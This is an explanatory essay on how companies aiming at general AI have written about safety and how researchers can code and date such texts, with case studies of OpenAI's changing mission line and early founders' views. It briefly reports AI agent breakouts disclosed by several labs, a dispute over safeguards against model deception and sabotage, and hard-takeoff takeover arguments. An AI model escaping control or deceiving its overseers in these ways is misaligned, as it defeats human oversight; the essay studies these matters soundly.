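# How companies aiming at general AI have written about safety since 2006, and how to measure it

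## Companies that aim at general AI, and what content analysis is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as a human can. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else is not AGI. For about twenty years, a changing group of companies has tried to build AGI. Many have published mission statements, blog posts, research papers, testing policies and, lately, pre-IPO filings that discuss what could go wrong.

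Researchers study these texts by content analysis, which turns text into data by applying stated rules for classifying what it says. Anyone who wants to use the results needs to know which methods of coding texts are reliable, meaning that different people get the same data from the same texts. They also need to know whether the attention a company gives to safety in writing predicts what it does afterwards.

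### The organisations

In the 2000s these companies were small. Ben Goertzel's Novamente and Peter Voss's Adaptive A.I., both American startups, set out to build general intelligence when most of the field was working on narrower programs. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its founders, and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

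The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, twice tried to list every general AI project before chatbots made the field widely known. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, about half of them in private corporations and five in China. DeepMind and OpenAI were already among the four largest, and the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Most of the 72 were not active on safety, and a few openly dismissed concerns about it.

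Most of the later entrants are rich. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Meta gathered its most ambitious AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were both founded in 2023. A frontier lab trains models at or near the highest capability of the time, and most of these companies are frontier labs or close to it. They do not share one definition of AGI, and a company's use of the label is weak evidence that it is working on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues separately counted projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, because they found so many.

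### Why the public texts matter

Researchers with no access to the companies' systems often have to rely on what the companies say, and on what former employees and journalists add. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that a breakout of AI agents at OpenAI fell outside the existing disclosure rules, and that the public knows of it because OpenAI revealed it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

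Regulators now rely on the texts too. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that train the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on how it will test models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

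A dispute over wording arose within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. Fines that could run into millions of dollars depended on a passage that informed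 readers interpreted differently.

Investors pay attention to what companies leave out as well as what they say. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that after SpaceX filed to go public, a shareholder group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that the filing left out the departure of xAI's co-founders.

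Musk sued OpenAI over its founding commitments. His lawyer argued that the company abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI argued that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, so the verdict didn't settle what the founders had committed to.

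### Coding one sentence

Suppose a company writes on its blog: "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and we will never ship a system that we cannot control."

An analyst who wants data from sentences like this first needs a corpus, the set of documents to analyse. It might be every post on the company's blog since 2020. Choosing the documents already depends on an idea of what safety is. For *What is Safety?* (2026), a study of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, De, Lima and Zou began with pages that contained the word "safety". They found the companies discussing related concerns under other names, so they widened the search to seven keywords, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and ended with 75 documents. Searching only for "safety" would have given them a different corpus and perhaps a different idea of what the companies meant by safety.

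The analyst then chooses the unit of analysis, the thing that receives a code. It can be a sentence, a document, a company, or a company in a given year. If the unit is the whole blog post, the analyst records only that the post mentions safety. If the unit is the sentence, the example is hard to code because it contains both a report of current practice and a promise about the future.

A code is a category that the analyst assigns to a unit. The codebook is the written list of codes, with rules and examples. One entry might read:

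> *Loss of control.* This code applies where the writer raises the possibility that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It covers "a system that we cannot control" but not an intruder taking over the company's servers.

The first coder follows this rule and assigns "loss of control" to the example. A second coder then works through the same sentences without seeing the first coder's answers. She takes "dangerous capabilities" to mean that the model could help someone make a weapon, and assigns "misuse". Both coders were careful, but the codebook had no rule for a sentence that raises two dangers. The analyst has to amend it, either by allowing two codes per sentence or by making the clause the unit. The coders then try again on fresh sentences, because on the old ones they would partly be remembering their discussion.

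Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or the same coder at a later time, assign the same codes. The percentage of matching codes overstates reliability when one code is very common, so researchers prefer measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

A code is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the two coders now agree on every sentence, and the company's sentences on loss of control rise from 10 in one year to 40 in the next. The company may have become more worried, or it may have hired a policy team that writes a lot, or come under a law that obliges it to address the topic. The count is reliable in all three cases, but it is a valid measure of worry only in the first. A code cannot be valid without being reliable, because if coders cannot agree on which sentences belong under it, the numbers reflect who did the coding.

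### What "safety" refers to

Much of the disagreement between coders comes from the different meanings of "safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the many definitions the word has acquired in AI, which vary with context and community. Five senses account for most uses of the word in company texts.

The most everyday sense of safety concerns harmful outputs, where the model produces something false, abusive or otherwise damaging in ordinary use. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the model to do harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. The two categories can overlap. The Jerusalem Post quoted SpaceX's share filing on allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images. A coder could classify that as harmful outputs, because the model made the images, or as misuse, because somebody asked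 for them. Either choice is acceptable if the codebook specifies it in advance.

Security means protecting the company's systems from intruders and, above all, protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Some researchers treat it as separate from safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harm, which excludes deliberate theft. Companies rarely separate the two so strictly, and a framework published under the Californian law must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights.

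Loss of control, as in the codebook entry above, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Extinction, the last of the five, differs from the others because it is an outcome that misuse or loss of control could lead to. A coding scheme that lists all five as alternatives and allows only one per sentence will therefore force bad choices. De and colleagues quote an Anthropic document that warns both of "large-scale devastation through deliberate misuse" and of AI systems acting on their own against their designers' intent. The scheme should have separate codes for how the harm comes about and how large it is.

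The word "catastrophic" covers harms of very different sizes. In ordinary speech and much writing on AI, it can extend to the end of humanity. The California Legislature defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, in one of a few listed ways. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, or evading its developer's control. A company that writes about "catastrophic risk" in a framework meant to satisfy that law may mean an incident with 51 casualties, so a coder who classifies the phrase as a reference to extinction could overstate what the company wrote.

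Safety pages also cover topics outside these five senses, such as privacy, bias and the effects of AI on work, and people disagree about whether those topics belong there. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover every harm from AI systems. They think many people in the field would agree if asked, yet treat bias and misinformation as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes from future systems. They call this a gap between the *manifest* concept, which people think they are using, and the *operative* one, which governs how they apply the word in practice. A company can likewise define safety broadly on its mission page and narrowly in its testing policy, so it is risky to use the company's own definition as the coding rule. It is safer to code each sense separately and add a code for anything that fits none of them, because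 splitting a code later means rereading everything, while merging two does not.

### Amount of talk, content of talk, and conduct

Even after separating the senses, a study might measure three different things about the invented company. The amount of talk is how much the company writes about safety, which here is one sentence of 20 words. The content of talk is what it writes, here a claim that it tests every model and a promise never to release an uncontrollable one. Conduct is what it does, including whether it ran the tests and whether it ever held a model back.

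Anthropic's October 2026 filing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, shows why the amount a company writes about risk is not a reliable measure of how much it cares about safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the filing's section on risks at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 for Anthropic and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But the second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, and Meta's figure dates from 2012, when it was a social network called Facebook. Anthropic's pages also cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff. The Jerusalem Post notes that US law requires companies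 to disclose risks, that disclosure helps to shield them from later lawsuits, and that listing an outcome does not mean expecting it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted Anthropic's warning that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Both can be right, because a share filing presents harm to the public as a reason the shares might lose value. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and lists regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation among the consequences. A coder who records only the danger will miss this, so content analysis needs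 a separate code for who bears the harm.

Conduct is the hardest to measure, and studies sometimes group it with statements without making this clear. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed a project as engaged on safety if it actively tried to make its AGI safe *or* said that it supported safety work by others. The opposite class included both projects that openly dismissed the concern and projects that had published nothing on it. They had only public information and acknowledged its limits, noting that few corporate projects stated profit as a goal although it may well have been one.

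To have predictive validity, a score taken from texts must predict later conduct. Testing this requires a record of conduct from after the texts were written. That record should not come from the company's own account of itself, or the test will only compare some of the company's statements with others. Such records are scarce. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment to argue that the model could not work independently for long, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

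## Choosing the organisations and the documents

A study of what AGI companies write starts with a list of companies, which depends on the rule for including them. A researcher can include a company because it describes itself as building AGI, because its leaders have said that they want to, or because its research suggests that goal. DeepMind and OpenAI qualify under all three rules, but large firms that also do many other things can qualify under one rule but not another.

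### Who counts as aiming at AGI

Google before its 2014 purchase of DeepMind fails on self-description because its stated mission was to organize the world's information. It passes on leaders' statements because its co-founder Larry Page said in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google. Coders might disagree about its research. Google engineers started the deep learning project Google Brain in 2011 and soon had a system that learned to detect cats in unlabelled video frames, which could be classed as a step toward general learning or as image recognition.

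A search of leaders' statements would include Meta before 2023 only if it covered phrases equivalent to "AGI" and counted a chief scientist as a leader. The company, then called Facebook, opened an AI research lab in 2013, but Mark Zuckerberg did not announce general intelligence as a company goal until January 2024. Yann LeCun, the lab's first head and later the company's chief AI scientist, had by then been writing about human-level machine intelligence for years. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized.

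Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support the building of AGI, but did not claim to be building it itself. In 2023 its researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which OpenAI had built. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted its own pursuit of AGI until October 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team the next month. It belongs on the list from 2019 if funders are included, or from 2025 if the list is limited to companies that say they are building general AI.

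Self-description is the easiest rule to apply, but it selects companies by what they write, which is also what the study measures. A company willing to write "AGI" on its website may also be more willing than its rivals to write about losing control of it. The research rule avoids this problem but needs more judgment. It is best to apply all the rules, record the year a company first meets each one and the document that shows it, and run the analysis on both a narrow list and a wide one. A result that appears only on the narrow list may hold only for companies that use the term "AGI".

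The list also needs a rule for companies that merge or change their names. DeepMind kept publishing under its own name after Google bought it in 2014, so it's sensible to give DeepMind its own row and record its parent company separately. Otherwise, Google's output would appear to change suddenly that year.

### Survivorship bias

Selecting only today's frontier labs and tracing their writing back in time produces survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that lasted.

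Suppose 20 startups were aiming at AGI in 2010, and 10 of them wrote about safety. By 2026 three are left, two of which wrote about safety. A researcher who starts from the survivors will report that two thirds of early AGI companies discussed safety, when the true figure was half. The researcher also cannot tell whether writing about safety helped a company raise money, because the companies that ran out of money are missing from the sample.

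A dated list of candidates avoids this. The researcher picks a starting date, say January 2010, and lists every company that met the inclusion rule on that date, using only sources from the time. The researcher then follows each one and records when and why it leaves the list, whether because it closed, was bought or gave up on general AI. Repeating this every few years catches new entrants. The surveys of AGI projects from 2017 and 2020 can serve as lists for those years. For earlier dates, the researcher has to work from conference programs, press reports and archived websites. Some bias will remain, because a company that failed in 2011 probably stopped paying for its website soon afterwards.

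### Which documents

Companies write for different readers, and the legal penalty for a false statement ranges from none to a prison sentence. The penalties below are from US law, which covers most of the companies.

| Document | Written for | Who approves it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding announcement or blog post | The public, customers, possible recruits | Executives and communications staff | Mostly lost reputation; consumer law covers deceptive claims about products |
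| Charter of principles | Staff, recruits, the public | Founders or the board | None, unless a legal document adopts its wording |
| Nonprofit's tax return | The tax authority and the public | An officer, who signs under penalty of perjury | Prosecution for a deliberate falsehood |
| Share filing | Investors and the markets regulator | Top executives and most of the directors | Investor lawsuits; prosecution for a deliberate falsehood |
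| Research paper | Other researchers | The authors, often after internal review | Correction, retraction, lost reputation |
| System card (a report on a model and its tests) | Users, researchers, regulators | Safety, legal and product staff | Since 2026, Californian fines for materially false claims about catastrophic risk |
| Safety framework | Regulators, researchers, the public | Senior management or the board | The same fines, and fines for not following it |
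| Testimony | Legislators | The witness, usually with lawyers' help | Prosecution for perjury; lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath |
| Job advert | Applicants | Hiring managers | Very little in practice |
| Executive's interview | The outlet's audience | Often only the speaker | Very little, unless it misleads investors |

A heavy penalty for false statements doesn't make a document the best evidence. It deters plain falsehoods, but it also gives lawyers a reason to replace checkable claims with uncheckable ones. It does little to deter false statements of purpose, because it is hard to prove that a company didn't hold a goal it stated. Job adverts carry almost no penalty, yet an advert for ten safety researchers is some evidence that the company plans to pay ten salaries. Researchers have to collect adverts as they appear, because companies remove them after filling the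 posts.

Mixing document types can create a false trend. Suppose a company publishes 10,000 words of blog posts a year, of which 1,000 concern safety. It then publishes its first three system cards in one year, each with 20,000 words on safety. Its yearly total on safety rises from 1,000 words to 61,000, although the blog has not changed. The researcher should record the type of every document, analyze each type separately, and compare two companies only on the types that both publish.

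It can also be hard to tell whose view an interview or paper expresses. An executive who talks about extinction on a podcast may be speaking for himself, and a paper by six employees may have passed a company review that blocked a less welcome one. It is safer to code both under the individuals' names and exclude them from the company's score, or at least to check whether the score changes without them.

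### Dating a text that can change

Companies can edit a web page without announcing it, and the date at the top often stays the same. They also delete pages, or move them so that old links fail. Public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine store copies of web pages, but they copy pages at irregular intervals, some sites block them, and pages that load their text by script may be saved blank. A page may therefore have existed in 2015 even if there is no archived copy from that year.

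A researcher who starts collecting now can do much better, by following four steps:

1. **Capture.** Save the page as a file and as an image, and ask a public archive to store its own copy, so that the evidence does not rest on the researcher's word.
2. **Hash.** Run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the string, so anyone can later check that nobody has altered the saved copy. Adverts and timestamps change the string too, so it helps to extract the main text and hash that separately.
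3. **Record the first-seen date.** Enter the date on which the researcher or an archive first saw this version, next to the date printed on the page.
4. **Compare versions.** Capture the page again on a schedule. When the hash of the text changes, run a program that marks the added and deleted words.

Comparing archived copies usually gives a range of dates for an edit. If a promise appears in an archive's copy of 3 March but not in its copy of 9 June, the company removed it during those 14 weeks. Recording 9 June as the date of removal would be falsely precise, and could place the edit after an event in May that it preceded.

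### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit files a yearly return, Form 990, with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The form has a line for the organisation's mission. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) points out that the IRS can use this line to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's public database of nonprofits, lists nine OpenAI returns, for 2016 to 2024, and warns that amended returns may be missing.

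Willison, a software developer, copied the mission line from each return and loaded the nine versions into Git, a program that programmers use to track changes in code, which displayed every edit as a marked-up comparison. The table uses the returns themselves for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, data from the 2016 and 2018 returns republished by the website Siviq, and Willison's copies for the other years.

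| Tax year | OpenAI's mission line | Words beginning with "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way is "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", while "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", to spread the benefits widely, to work as part of a larger community and to "openly share our plans and capabilities". | 1 |
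| 2018, 2019 | The same, without the sentence about community and sharing plans. | 1 |
| 2020 | The same as 2018, without "as a whole" and with "OpenAI believes" in place of "We think". | 1 |
| 2021 | To "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return. OpenAI itself will now "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". | 1 |
| 2022, 2023 | The same as 2021, except that the AI now "safely benefits humanity". | 2 |
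| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Nothing else. | 0 |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, spotted the last change. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he describes noticing, while reviewing the newest return, that "safely" was gone. The press reported the change in February 2026 but got some details wrong. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but it was in the mission line only for 2022 and 2023. The returns also contain six wordings, so the statement changed five times, not six. The coverage's main point is still right, because every mission line up to 2023 mentioned safe AI and the line for 2024 does not.

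Collecting text from the filings can also introduce errors. On the first page of OpenAI's return for 2022, the mission line reads only "See Schedule O", and the text is in an appendix near the end. A program that collected only the first page would have missed the mission in the year OpenAI added "safely" to it. Siviq's page on the 2016 return shows two versions of the mission near the top. The first omits the sentence about sharing plans, which appears in the raw data further down the page.

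The dates of the returns also need care, because OpenAI signs each one about eleven months after the end of the year it covers. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* shows that the company's secretary signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the 2023 return, which still included "safely", on 13 November 2024, and the 2024 return, which omitted it, on 17 November 2025. The filed text therefore changed between those two dates. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Dating the new wording to 2024 would place it before the restructuring, but OpenAI signed it three weeks afterwards.

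Ebrahim thinks the new wording signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The timing gives him some support. Gioino reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured, and OpenAI removed the clause about financial return at the same time as the word "safely". Ebrahim also argues, more narrowly, that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it.

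Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which is to benefit humanity. OpenAI planned to reach that goal "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Its website still lists safety among the mission's requirements.

Older documents support OpenAI on the wording. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, already gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the tax returns kept older wording for years. In the return for 2020, the mission line still refers to "digital intelligence", while the description of the year's work, on the next page, gives the mission as developing AGI that benefits humanity. A lawyer or an accountant may therefore have made some of the 2025 changes to match the Charter.

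The rest of the 2024 return is also evidence against a general retreat from safety. Its description of the year's work still refers to building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and covers a new board committee on safety and security. Words beginning with "safe" appear 11 times in that description, against 3 times in the one for 2023. The 2024 description is longer, but not by enough to explain the increase. A word count over the whole form would therefore suggest that OpenAI's attention to safety had risen, while the mission line alone would suggest that it had fallen sharply.

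The edit shows that OpenAI's chief executive signed a formal statement of purpose that no longer mentioned safety or freedom from financial pressure. It does not show why these were removed, or whether the company did less safety work afterwards. If leaving out "safely" meant that safety was a low priority, OpenAI would have cared less about safety in 2016 than in 2023, which is not what its critics believe. The loss of the financial clause is easier to interpret because it matches a change in the company's structure that other documents confirm.

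A tax return is also a weak source for OpenAI's priorities. The nonprofit that files it had 113 employees in 2018 and one in 2024, because the work had moved to the for-profit side. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University quoted by WTOP, cautioned that such forms are poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does.

Ebrahim's point about accountability holds up better against these objections than his point about priorities. To keep the attorneys general of California and Delaware from blocking its restructuring, OpenAI agreed that directors of the new corporation would consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *Update* (2026), calls this the most important of 20 concessions. The wording of the mission therefore now limits what directors may consider in those decisions. The older wording explicitly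 included safety, whereas a director would now have to argue that AGI cannot benefit all of humanity unless it is safe.

OpenAI seems to be keeping the short version of its mission, since Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, gives the nonprofit's mission in almost the same words. The nonprofit should also file more tax returns. Gioino describes the 2024 return as the last for which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, but Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation*, explains that the renamed nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, and public charities of its size must keep filing returns.

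## What companies wrote about safety from 2006 to 2019

OpenAI's mission is easy to follow because nine dated versions of it exist. Most companies that aimed at AGI before 2020 left much less, such as a lecture, a few essays by the founder, or some sentences on a website. The best guide to the websites is often the 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which quotes a line or two for each project and gives the address of the source. They collected the quotations between June and September 2020, but the quoted pages may be several years older.

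### Peter Voss's companies

Peter Voss started Adaptive A.I. in 2001 and, according to Singularity Weblog, a call-automation company named Smart Action in 2008. He gave his early views on risk in a lecture at a law conference in December 2005, published as Voss (2006), *Implications of Adaptive Artificial Intelligence for Legal Rights and Obligations*. He expected AGI in three to six years.

Voss thought people should be more afraid of an AGI without a mind of its own than of one with it. He argued that a machine that is purely a tool is only as moral as its user, while one with its own mind might well be "benign, rational, and moral". He saw "little evidence" that AGI would harm people unless somebody designed it to, and was much more concerned about its power in "the wrong human hands". He contrasted his own company with the military, saying that an AGI built to kill an enemy would have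 a different psychology from one built to help people in their daily lives.

This depends on the claim that virtues such as honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality. Voss said he had no room to defend his more controversial statements and referred readers to other essays. If the claim is false, a machine with its own mind could be the more dangerous of the two, because it might act immorally without anyone directing it to.

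Voss had little faith in law. Governments might try to keep AGI for themselves and forbid it to everyone else, but he thought events would move too fast for that. He relied instead on good design by a well-meaning company, with help from "a core group of advisors" at Adaptive A.I. He did not name the advisors or say whether they could overrule him, and he accepted no limit on his own work. His reference list includes an FAQ on the company's website. Anyone coding the company's position should look for it in web archives, because it would be better evidence than a lecture. By 2015 Voss had founded another company, AGI Innovations, and Fitzgerald and colleagues quote an interview from that year in which he still spoke of "risks and dangers".

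### Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel wrote far more about risk, though not at first. In the closing lines of an early 2007 article, Goertzel, then chief executive of Novamente, promised "a path to superhuman AGI" and new ways to experiment with immortality, and did not mention danger. The next year, Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety, funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's code. Goertzel also took the title of director of research at the institute.

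By October 2010 he was arguing with the institute's followers, some of whom had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He answered in a long blog post, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) keeps a copy.

Goertzel agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design proved to be safe will very probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

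1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI reached a certain level, it would be fairly likely to improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people could not stop.
4. A hard takeoff would very probably end badly unless it began from a design proved to be friendly.

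He found the first "reasonably plausible". He disputed the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had very obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no firm view on the odds of a bad outcome after that, and hoped to form one from experiments with early systems.

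He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. It would depend on the laws of physics as currently understood, which might change, and on an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He thought only one design, his own, might be provably safe, but it needed too much computing power to build.

Goertzel's remedy depends on people getting enough warning. It makes sense if early systems are weak and improve slowly, because researchers can then learn from their mistakes. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics along with their thinking, develop a theory from the results, and then let humanity decide what to do next. One option he listed was to "pause AGI development because of the risks". So he accepted that work like his might have to stop, but he did not say who would decide this for humanity or what evidence would justify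 it. He also counted delay as a harm, because people were dying of diseases that AGI might cure.

Like Voss, he worried more about "nasty humans" with an early AGI than about a machine acting alone. That worry is awkward for an open-source project, since anyone can copy the code. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) admitted that terrorists might use open code to build something terrible. But they distrusted self-appointed elites, and argued that a closed group could lose its secrets to a defector or an attacker, and that open code would let outsiders find flaws. They called their preference for openness an intuition and acknowledged arguments on the other side.

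Their nine remedies include teaching an AGI ethics in stages, as one would a child, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. The ninth is to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later". They feared that if careful developers waited, better technical infrastructure would let people with less interest in ethics rush ahead by brute force. They thought a failed ban on AGI could be riskier than no ban, and they expected a ban to fail because nobody could define the line between AGI and ordinary AI, and because countries that ignored the ban would gain an advantage.

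Goertzel continued to debate the institute. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by listing what the two men agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

The websites of Goertzel's projects contain less about safety than his essays do. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote OpenCog's belief that an AGI should be able to behave more ethically than any human being, and its report that detailed design work had "done nothing to degrade this belief". They recorded no position on safety for SingularityNET, which Goertzel launched in 2017. His essays are therefore a poor substitute for statements from the projects themselves.

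### Numenta

Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky started Numenta to build machines that work like the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in perception and reasoning. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote Hawkins as saying in 2015, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity."

One of Hawkins's reasons was that the real danger lay in self-replication, and an intelligent machine need not be able to replicate itself. He said this in a 2014 talk, but the record is third-hand. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a blog post, quotes a summary of the talk by the trade publication EE Times. In a 2015 essay for the technology site Re/code, Hawkins added that a machine modelled on the neocortex would not have human desires, and that learning takes too long for intelligence to explode. In a 2016 interview with Recode, both founders again told people not to fear a machine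 takeover. *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*, a post on Numenta's forum, reports that Hawkins contrasted the "new brain" of intellect with the "old brain", and asked how people could shed more of the old one.

Bender (2015), writing for himself and not the company on Numenta's public mailing list, unintentionally exposed a weakness in this argument. In *Response to Jeff Hawkins interview*, he wrote that an isolated cortex "can cause nothing", because it needs older parts of the brain to learn perception and control. He expected Numenta's system to need some equivalent of those parts. If he was right, a neocortex alone is harmless largely because it cannot act, and a useful machine would need other parts that Hawkins's argument does not show to be safe.

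Hawkins saw no threat from the machines, so he proposed no remedy. In 2017 he wrote that "the future success and even survival of humanity may depend on" building them.

### Cycorp, Vicarious and GoodAI

Cycorp's record on safety is the thinnest. Doug Lenat started its project, Cyc, in 1984 to give computers common sense through a huge store of written-out knowledge. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated Cyc as active on safety, but their evidence is a passage from the website of Lucid, a company that tried to commercialize the technology. Lucid promised "detailed, logical justifications" for each conclusion, so that experts could review the reasoning and trust it more. The passage is about preventing wrong or unexplained answers through good design. Its purpose was to sell software, and it does not mention loss of control.

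Vicarious, founded in San Francisco in 2010, planned to automate more and more tasks with robots until it reached AGI. On its principles page, the company promised to "maintain high standards of industrial safety" and to deal with "many safety issues as we develop our products". This tre
ated AGI much like factory equipment, yet co-founder Scott Phoenix said that AGI would be "virtually the last invention humankind will ever make". His phrase echoes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but the quotation from Phoenix omits Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

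Vicarious also chose a legal form that reportedly let it put social benefit ahead of profit. The other founder, Dileep George, wrote a Washington Post opinion piece, George (2020), *Killer Robots?*, whose full title ends "Let's Not Get Ahead of Ourselves". The year is the one listed on Vicarious's website, and the newspaper may have published the piece earlier.

GoodAI, a Czech company led by the game developer Marek Rosa, had a safety team and published work on how to avoid a dangerous race to AGI. On its home page, the company said its goal was to "develop safe general artificial intelligence – as fast as possible". The mission on its "about" page was nearly the same but left out the word "safe", so a coder's conclusion about the company's priorities could depend on which page they had saved. The company also insisted that building AGI "is not a race", which is hard to reconcile with "as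 fast as possible".

### Companies that dismissed the concern

The survey also covers smaller companies whose leaders rejected worries about AGI, for quite different reasons.

Cerenaut, an Australian company, wrote in 2019 that it was "not worried" about a runaway "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal. It argued that debating such distant risks distracted the public from harm AI was already doing. This argument about priorities could be right even if the distant risk is real.

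Eray Özkural, who founded Celestial Intellect Cybernetics in Turkey, called AGI risk a "schizophrenic delusion" in 2017. According to a podcast's description of his views, he thought the doomsayers wanted research money and wanted to stop AI they disapproved of. Even if he was right about their motives, their arguments could be sound. Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company founded in 2018, thought it "better to have more intelligence in the world". Like Voss, she seems to have assumed that intelligence brings good behavior.

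Richard Loosemore's company Susaro is harder to classify. In a 2014 paper, Loosemore called the doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent", while Susaro's website promised systems so safe that it would be "virtually impossible for them to become unfriendly". Fitzgerald and colleagues rated Susaro as active on safety, although a coder who had read only the 2014 paper might have rated the company as dismissive.

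### DeepMind

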